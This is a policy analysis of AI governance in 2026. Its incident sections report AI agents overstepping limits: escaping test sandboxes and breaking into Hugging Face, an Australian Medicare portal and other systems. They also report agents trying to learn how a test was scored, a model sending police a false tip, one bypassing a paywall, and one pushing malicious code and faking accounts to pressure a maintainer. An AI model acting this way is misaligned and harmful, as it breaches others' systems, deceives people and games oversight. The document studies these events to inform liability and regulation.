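The White House can settle disputes between departments, which neither CAISI nor the NSA can do. Officials justify involving several departments by saying that AI affects so many industries, and an arrangement like that needs someone to coordinate it. But the people coordinating it are political appointees, who can favour one company over another. The long fight with Anthropic makes this a real concern, and because the framework is secret, it would be hard to prove whether they had done so.

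The White House has nevertheless been gaining influence. On October 5 Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI "czar" and gave a task force under him 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A month later PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, which had by then been renamed, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This gives the White House some of the technical expertise it was short of, but it also means that the staff who test the models now answer in part to the people with the greatest political interest in the results.

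These three bodies are competing for jurisdiction, and the public has lost CAISI's reports as a result. They also all lack the legal power to make a developer submit a model for testing. If a company refused, the NSA's director could still label its model as dangerous, but to stop the release quickly, the government would probably have to send another export control letter.

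## July to December 2026: AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Unlike in the hospital example, there were no criminals behind the attack for the FBI to look for. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models whose hacking skills the company was testing. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone outside the test.

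### What the agents reached, and who knew

The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had got into five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. Hugging Face thought the agents wanted the answers to the test, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

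More cases came out over the next three months. CNN reported Meta's in August, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September.

| Who ran the agents | What they reached | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, in July | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which announced it on July 21 |
| OpenAI | An Australian Medicare data portal, in June | The Australian government heard in September |
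| Anthropic | Outside systems, in four incidents | Anthropic reviewed its tests after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed the incidents between July 30 and September 9 |
| Meta | One company | Meta confirmed it |
| Google | Three companies | Google confirmed it |
| UK AI Security Institute | A public software project, in July | The institute published an investigation in October |

Anthropic's staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) argues that the models reasonably assumed that the outside systems were part of the simulation, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

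Other agents acted without authorisation but did not break into a company. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four non-profits against five developers, cites press reports of two such cases involving Anthropic's models. In one, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In the other, a model got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

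Nobody has a reliable total of these incidents. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account that puts the number across several companies in the tens of thousands. The figures presumably cover different things, since no law defines what developers must count.

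### Three months before Australia heard

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, so its data are among the most sensitive a government holds. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The delay is more worrying than the damage. Laws on reporting data breaches, including Australia's, generally put the duty on the organisation that holds the data. That makes sense for an ordinary hack, because the hacker will not report it, but it doesn't work when the organisation has not noticed the break-in and only a company on another continent has a record of it. California's law on AI incidents would probably not have helped either, because it mostly covers disasters.

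Either OpenAI knew about the breach in June and withheld this from a foreign government for months, or its monitoring had failed. In the second case, a duty to report would have made no difference until someone looked for a breach.

### When the operator is a government

In July the UK AI Security Institute, which studies what powerful models might do, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on and the safeguards against hacking switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

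*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a replay of the scenario in which the institute told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often. This weakens the excuse, at least for this model, that it attacks only because it thinks everything is simulated.

It is hard to say which public body should act on this case. The FTC and the American attorneys general sue companies, and they are not going to sue a British research institute. Britain's own hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act, requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. The institute investigated itself and published the results, which the law did not require, but an outside investigation would have been better. The same problem would arise in the United States if CAISI or the NSA lost control of a model, because no outside body would obviously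 take the case.

### The hacking law needs someone who meant to break in

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out that a person who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did would be committing a crime under the CFAA. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether the Act could also apply to the company.

Intent is the obstacle, because the Act's main offence requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Justice Department tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says its staff did not know the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until Hugging Face told them.

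Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department unit on cybersecurity, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Bailey may be more cautious than some prosecutors, because he helped write the policy that steered the department away from charging well-meaning security researchers. But his reading of the statute is common. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) found legal experts who thought a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden, because there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack other networks.

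People who want charges often cite the case of Robert Morris, a student who in 1988 released a program that spread much faster than he had planned and disabled part of the early internet. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. The case helps prosecutors less than it seems to, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had set up its test to keep the agents in.

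A federal appeals court touched on the question in early August, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's software shops on Amazon for its users, which Amazon called unauthorised access. Techdirt reports that the court refused to uphold an order blocking the software, and held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the Act. A prosecutor therefore has to identify the person who did the accessing. A shopper who sends an agent to Amazon wants it to go there, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to go to Hugging Face.

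The Justice Department had charged nobody by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Techdirt quotes the news site TechCrunch's suggestion that the department might be keener to prosecute if the developer were Chinese or if the agents had hit critical infrastructure. That may be true, and if so, the department is partly choosing not to act. But prosecutors would have the same trouble proving intent against a Chinese company, so the main problem is still a gap in the law.

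### Does the next break-in count as knowing?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and AI, gave Johnson the best reply to Bailey. Kajunju argued that only the first company whose agents broke into something could say it had no idea they would, because after a second, third or fourth case everyone in the industry knows it can happen.

The dates make this argument harder for OpenAI to make. Its agents breached the Medicare portal in June, before they attacked Hugging Face, and Fortune reported in October that most of the cases OpenAI had published by then were from May or June. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test. If OpenAI's staff saw those signs, the attack on Hugging Face was not the first case they had seen.

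But Kajunju's argument establishes less than the CFAA requires. A company that runs a thousand tests knowing that a few agents will probably escape is aware of a risk. Taking that risk without a good reason is what criminal lawyers call recklessness, but the CFAA punishes recklessness about damage only after an intentional break-in. A charge under the Act would be more plausible if repeated incidents made a company practically certain that its next test would end inside someone else's network, and it ran the test anyway. There is no public evidence that any developer has done that.

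Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained the difficulty to a Senate subcommittee at the end of September. He said the published reports on the Hugging Face attack "would read like a criminal indictment" with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Ohm told the senators that neither the civil nor the criminal hacking laws are well equipped to cover what agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. He was not saying that OpenAI had committed a crime. In his thought experiment, an employee breaks into a competitor's computers for the company's benefit, and a court can treat the employee's intent as the company's own. An AI agent is neither an employee nor an "agent" in the legal sense, so there is no intent to attribute to the company. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler adds that even if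 an agent understood that its target was real, this would not by itself settle the question of legal intent, but it could affect whether a court thinks the company supervised the agent properly.

Mills reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubted that this would help, partly because laws like the CFAA are supposed to work the same way whatever the technology.

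Recklessness seems the most sensible standard for an operator's criminal liability. A law that still required intent would not cover the Hugging Face attack, while one that required no fault at all could criminalise a small business that rented an agent to do its accounts. Under a recklessness standard, a developer would not be liable if its agents escaped once because of an error nobody could have expected, but would be if it kept running the same test without fixing the error.

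Hugging Face could sue OpenAI under the CFAA, but it would need to prove the same intent, and negligence would be easier to prove. As Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains, a victim would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against harm it could have foreseen, and each new break-in makes the next one easier to foresee. Kajunju's argument works much better in negligence cases than in criminal law.

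### Ferguson changes course, up to a point

Section 5 of the FTC Act does not require proof of intent, so the FTC avoids the main problem with the CFAA. It was less clear whether its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would use Section 5. He had opposed the Rytr case and later cancelled the order. In early 2025 he also objected to part of a staff report on partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies, because he thought that part speculated about harm to competition. He wanted to give the industry "the space to realize its full potential".

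On September 25, 2026, Ferguson said at a Reuters event that existing law already covered AI agents. He complained that companies talk about agents as if they were people to avoid blame. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Five days later, the press reported that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month.

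Ferguson has changed his position less than these events suggest. In the Rytr case, he objected to punishing a company for what its customers might do when nobody had shown that any customer had done it. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents themselves, and the agents did break into other organisations' systems. He still opposes new laws for now, and he warned against listening only to the large AI companies about how to regulate them.

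His comparison with a tool is too simple, however, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI may still be to blame for carelessness, but the FTC would have to prove it.

As usual, the practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

It should be easy to prove that Hugging Face's customers could not have avoided these break-ins, because they had no part in OpenAI's test and no way of knowing about it.

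The injury is harder to prove. Five datasets are not many, and the agents do not seem to have cost consumers money. The FTC could rely on the words "likely to cause" and argue that more capable agents will do more damage. It would also have to explain why the users of another company's platform count as consumers whom OpenAI injured. The agency's data security cases mostly concerned companies that had failed to protect their own customers.

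OpenAI can argue that its testing benefits the public, because people are safer if developers find out how well their models can hack. That is a good argument for testing, but not for testing in a badly isolated environment. After the attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The FTC could cite these changes to argue that the company could have had most of the benefit with much less risk.

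A deception case may be simpler. If a company falsely told customers that it tested its models under close supervision, the FTC would need to show that the claim was misleading and mattered to customers, but it wouldn't have to weigh costs and benefits. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can also enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in late September. The commitments are voluntary, but a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers.

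Zweifel-Keegan also thinks Ferguson has created a de facto federal standard by saying that "audit trails tell the real story". Companies would be wise to keep records of who authorised each task and what limits they set. But a remark at a conference is not legally binding, and a future chairman could ignore it.

Even if the FTC won, it could not seek penalties for a first violation under Section 5 alone. It would probably get an order requiring better security and outside audits, and could seek penalties if a company broke that order. The investigation itself may be more useful, because the FTC can demand internal records that neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government can easily get.

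METR is likely to be more useful to the investigation as a source of evidence than as a defendant. It did not build the models, and most non-profits are outside the FTC's authority. Treating it as a suspect could also discourage other outside evaluators from looking into the next incident.

### California's case

The states acted first. On August 3, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and said it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama sent the company a subpoena on August 20. California announced an investigation in early September, sent a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

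The agents had escaped from an internal test, but some of the states were still unsure what had happened. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July. The difference matters because rules on what a company may sell would not have covered the test.

California investigated for about ten weeks before it sued, and its account is much more precise. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, deliberately removed the safeguards it puts on public versions, used a flawed environment to contain them, and did not monitor them properly. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it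 days later.

This is an argument about negligence, but the attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not sue for negligence. A negligence claim normally belongs to whoever suffered the damage, which would be Hugging Face or its customers. Bonta relied on two laws that let the state act for the public, and neither was written with AI in mind:

- California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and monitoring.
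- The public nuisance law, parts of which date from 1872, covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

The claim about misleading statements looks stronger. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI will find that assurance hard to defend, because it learned of a two-day attack by its own agents from the victim.

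The nuisance claim is less tested. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous. But lead paint had already harmed many children, while most of the harm Bonta describes has not happened yet. The judge would have to decide how likely another attack is and how bad it might be.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The table shows that others had the same problem, which may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but this does not answer the allegation that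 it misled people.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. Suing should help him get more information, since a court can order a defendant to hand over documents and make its staff testify.

California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted every person the company had misled. The state also wants restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

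The court orders that Bonta wants would matter more than the money, because they could change how OpenAI runs its tests. Like the October lawsuits by other states, they raise the concern that one state's judge would make policy for the whole country. California can answer that concern better than Iowa can, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

Private groups have also sued. On September 29, a public interest law non-profit sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. In November, the four non-profits sued the five developers under the same Unfair Competition Law. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. The attorney general does not have to show this, so his case is more likely to reach the question of what OpenAI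 should have done.

### The December 2 hearing

By the time a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on December 2, the FTC was investigating and California had sued. The members and witnesses still disagreed about whether the law was adequate.

In *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, White reports that Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said he wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate before we start writing new ones". He mentioned the laws on fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. The break-ins point to a gap in the last of these. The CFAA can be used against a criminal who uses an agent to hack, but probably not against a developer whose agent hacks without instructions. Fraud and theft charges would face much the same problem, because they also depend on intent.

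Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist now at the Abundance Institute, made a better case for existing law. He recommended using Section 5 and urged Congress to press the FTC to act. "People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives," he said, and the law can require them to take reasonable care (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

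The cases support Chilson on the facts. A configuration error connected Anthropic's models to the internet, and the British institute chose to switch the safeguards off. His complaint that agencies were not using their powers was already somewhat out of date. But no court has yet decided that careless testing is unfair to consumers, and Chilson himself said that current law might give developers too little reason to prevent catastrophes, in which case a clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks might be needed.

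Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, wanted developers to be responsible for securing their own systems. He rejected the excuse that a model was "too strong or unpredictable to control" when the company's own security had holes. The Hugging Face attack supports his position well, as does OpenAI's later promise to improve its isolation. Frost and Chilson are closer than their parties' positions suggest, since both blame the people who set up the tests. They differ mainly on whether Congress should define developers' duty in law beforehand or leave the FTC and the courts to decide it after each incident.

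Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for duties to test the most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and give independent evaluators access.

The break-ins happened during tests, so they are poor evidence for compulsory testing, although there are good reasons to test models before release. More tests could lead to more escapes unless somebody also sets rules for running them safely, and the British case shows that government testers need those rules too.

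These incidents are somewhat better evidence for giving evaluators access. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR published details that were not in OpenAI's first announcement, but it could investigate only because OpenAI let it.

Plummer's case for reporting is the strongest. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told the subcommittee that the government gets only a narrow view of attacks on private companies until CISA finishes its reporting rule. That is true, but the rule is for organisations that have suffered an attack, so it would not make a developer report an attack by its own agents.

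Burlison warned that a regulation can take two or three years to write, by which time the technology will have changed. This is a serious objection to detailed rules on how to isolate a model, but a weak one to requiring companies to notify the owner of any system their agents have entered, because that requirement would need little updating. With such a requirement, the Australian government could have learned of the Medicare breach sooner, provided OpenAI had noticed it. The requirement would not have helped Hugging Face, which found out about its own breach before OpenAI did.

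## 2023 to 2026: existing regulators, a coordinating body or a new AI agency

If developers had to report break-ins by their AI agents, a public body would have to receive the reports and be able to act on them. Britain leaves such work to its existing regulators. The European Union has set up an office that works alongside national authorities. Several members of the US Congress want a new regulator for the most capable models.

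### Britain relies on its existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which listed five principles, including safety, fairness and a way for people to contest decisions. The government asked each regulator to apply them in its own field. Ministers did not write the principles into law, fearing that rigid rules would hold back innovation.

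In early 2024 ministers asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The plans showed the advantage of already knowing an industry, which a new AI agency would have needed years to learn. The medicines regulator, which also covers medical devices, planned to move many AI products into stricter risk classes, so that manufacturers could no longer self-certify them. The Financial Conduct Authority explained how its rules on consumer protection and senior managers' responsibilities already applied to AI.

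Financial regulators can also press firms to follow their advice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found this in a joint statement on AI and cybersecurity that British authorities issued in 2026. The statement creates no statutory duty, but a bank that ignores it can expect its supervisor to raise it at their next meeting.

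The House of Commons science committee was less satisfied with the overall approach. In August 2023 it urged the government to introduce an AI bill. In May 2024 it called the £10 million that ministers had promised regulators for AI work "clearly insufficient".

More money would not have solved every problem, because a regulator can act only within its field. Ofcom could act on a fake nude that Grok posted on X, but not on the same picture in Grok's own app. No regulator's field covers general-purpose models. The AI Security Institute tests them, but it has no statutory mandate and sees only what companies choose to submit.

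The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised a law for developers of the most powerful models, but had not passed one by December 2026. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill that September. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks.

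A reasonable argument for this order is that most of the leading developers are American and might delay releasing models in Britain if its law were much stricter than other countries' laws. But international principles would not let the institute demand a model for testing. Parliament could give it that power while Burnham negotiates.

### The EU splits the work between Brussels and national capitals

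The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates models from the systems that companies build with them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Each member state had to name its authorities by August 2, 2025, and many missed the deadline.

Among the governments that did choose, Spain created a new AI agency, while Ireland divided the work among more than a dozen existing regulators. The EU's design therefore contains the other two, and a company may deal with a specialist AI agency in one country and a telecoms regulator in another.

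Developers of the models with the greatest risks must test them for weaknesses and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the rules and to require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Schwab and colleagues found bodies that evaluate AI in 11 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, and the AI Office was the only one that could act on what it found. The office can also hire contractors such as METR, which has a contract to help it assess the risk that developers lose control of a model.

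Reports about high-risk systems normally go to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The company has up to 15 days to report, 10 if someone died, or two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A 2026 revision of the Act lets a defined group of companies report directly to the AI Office instead, which makes reporting somewhat more centralised.

This division of labour is useful because each body would struggle to do the other's job. If an AI system misreads scans in a Spanish hospital, a national authority can visit the hospital, and the AI Office in Brussels can find out whether the underlying model has the same fault elsewhere.

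The main objection is that slow members and weak political support can limit how well the whole system works. The 2026 revision postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027, so there is little evidence about whether national authorities handle reports well. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy writer Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against leading developers politically fragile. The US Justice Department's support for X against the Commission suggests he is right to worry, although that case concerns a different law.

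### From "An FDA for Algorithms" to the Senate

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made the best-known early case for a new American agency in his paper *An FDA for Algorithms*, first posted in 2016. He argued that criminal law and private lawsuits would work badly for algorithms whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires manufacturers to show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

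Tutt wanted the agency to have similar powers over the most dangerous algorithms. It would sort algorithms by complexity and potential harm, and could require companies to disclose information or limit how people used a product. He thought this would need expert staff, political independence and one set of rules for the whole country.

The idea of a new AI agency reached a much wider audience on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating one to license the most capable models. Under his proposal, the agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, mostly through existing agencies. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would outmanoeuvre any new agency that lacked money and scientific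 expertise.

The comparison with drugs supports testing before release, but it is weaker in other ways. A trial can measure whether a drug works because the drug has a fixed formula and an approved use, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses and its developer may change it every few weeks. AI models can also do damage before anyone sells them, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Congress did not create the agency. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a September 2025 Senate bill that proposed putting an evaluation programme in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law. The main bills of 2026 would instead put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. This regulator would be an office under a cabinet secretary rather than the politically independent agency Tutt had in mind. Independence would be harder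 to achieve now anyway, because the president can fire the heads of independent agencies.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill was based on one part of a broader draft they had published in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It had three sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

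The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the text stood in July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. Developers' duties would grow with their size:

- Anyone who has trained a frontier model would report a "critical safety incident" to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer was following it.
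- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would report to the under secretary at least every six months.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

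These limits address much of the criticism of Commerce's June export order against Anthropic, an order that was secret and hard to challenge. The bill would also make its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been law in June, Commerce could not have used export controls for that purpose.

The under secretary could not fine anyone. The U.S. attorney general would have to sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so enforcement would depend on the Justice Department, as it does for the FCC's robocall fines. But the bill has a backup that the FCC lacks, because state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could also sue.

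The bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator expanding its reach. It could also become a serious weakness if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, because only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### Rival bills and a leaked draft

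The July bill would have prevented states from imposing their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting rules for catastrophic risks. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said this would avoid a patchwork of state rules. California, New York and Illinois had already enacted such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

By December Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, although Trahan was still talking to him. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the revised bill with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

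The bills differ most in who does the testing. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Like FRONTIER, MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations, but it would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

SAFE goes furthest. Under it, the government would set safety standards for models, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would help a company in Hugging Face's position more than any report to the government. Johnson adds that companies would have to disclose how they were automating their own research.

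The bill's sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Anthropic had circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published on October 16. Under it, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Requiring a court's approval protects developers from a hostile official, but the government may not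 have time for a hearing if people are already using the model to attack hospitals.

This table compares the two working systems with two of the bills.

| Design | Who receives reports | Who can block a model | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Existing regulators, under their own rules | Nobody in general, though regulators can stop some uses | Taxpayers and the industries that fund their regulators |
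| EU AI Act | AI Office for models, national authorities for most systems | European Commission | Mostly EU and national taxpayers |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Under secretary of commerce | Commerce secretary, for up to 90 days at a time | Developers pay auditors, verifiers and registration fees, and taxpayers pay for the rest |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably the new Commerce regulator | Commerce secretary | Probably taxpayers, since evaluators would work for the government |

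None of the American bills is close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. The White House may also object. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

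### What existing reporting channels miss

Many governments have tried to avoid setting up a new body by making an existing one responsible for AI. Schwab and colleagues studied this in the EU and 19 countries that have no developer of frontier models, including Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. They read the legal texts and recorded each provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting.

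About four in five of the 144 public bodies identified existed before they began working on AI. Of the 31 that governments had created or proposed for AI, only four had enforcement powers, and one of those was still a proposal in a Kenyan bill.

The study found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, eight of which used channels that already existed under rules on financial crime, cyberattacks, data protection and online safety. A government that reuses a channel saves time because the companies already know whom to contact and the regulator already has power over them.

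But the duty to report usually still covers only the kinds of incident it was written for. Suppose a bank's AI adviser recommends unsuitable investments to thousands of pensioners. If nobody has stolen money or data and the computers are working normally, the bank may have no duty to report under the rules on suspicious payments, data breaches or outages, even though customers could lose their savings.

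South Korea's general AI law places binding duties on developers but includes no channel for reporting incidents. The only duty to report an AI incident is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, so a hospital with a similar failure has nowhere to report it under these rules.

Governments can make small changes to what must be reported without creating a new agency, as Israel and India have done. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial companies to file a report when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or a deepfake, and it can pick out those reports later. India has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report to its cybersecurity agency within six hours.

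The study supports using sector regulators, but it does not show that their reporting works, because Schwab and colleagues recorded what the rules require, not how many reports arrived or what anyone did with them. The sample of eight provisions is also small. The best evidence of results comes from Chile, where an expert told the researchers that shops' chatbots had begun to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it.

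### The definitions that are missing

Creating a new agency would not by itself settle what triggers a response, because somebody still has to define an AI incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases, from a state-sponsored cyberattack to an alleged plot to use ricin. Five cases qualified for a full response, two for a warning and three for neither.

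The criteria handled sudden, severe incidents well. They had more trouble with harm that builds up through many small events, partly because several definitions were missing or too vague:

- **Psychological harm.** The severity scale had no good description of distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Neither the sexual deepfakes nor the harm from chatbots counted as severe in any single category.
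- **Harm to health.** The EU's AI Act covers "serious harm to a person's health" but gives developers no measure of how serious the harm must be.
- **Fundamental rights.** The Act also covers violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer would first have to work out which laws those are and what a violation would look like in its data.
- **Common categories.** OpenAI counts users who show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures conversations that might disempower people. A regulator cannot add the two together.

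The rules also tend to assess one event at a time. At its peak, Grok was making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, according to figures Gomez and colleagues cite. Each image might count as a moderate harm, so a system that judges each one separately would never trigger an alert. About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show the signs of distress that OpenAI counts, but their distress has no clear start date from which a reporting deadline could run.

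Financial regulation offers two better models. European banks must assess computer failures with the same cause together when deciding whether they are serious enough to report. Financial companies also compare fraud losses with a normal level and investigate when losses rise too far above it. An AI regulator could similarly require a report when signs of distress among a chatbot's users rose unusually fast, without identifying one conversation as the incident.

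The test is limited because the researchers chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results themselves. Two of them also worked on the study of 20 jurisdictions, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. But anyone can check the test's main examples against the text of the laws.

Unlike California's law, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt. Under that version, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. But the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, and the bill does not require the developer to tell the victim.

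### Expertise and speed

An existing regulator understands the harm better than the AI model that caused it, and the reverse would be true of a new AI agency. The government also has few AI specialists, and spreading them over dozens of agencies could leave each with one or two. A central body could put them to better use. The obvious candidate, CAISI, has about 30 staff and has spent much of 2026 in a dispute over whether it should test models at all.

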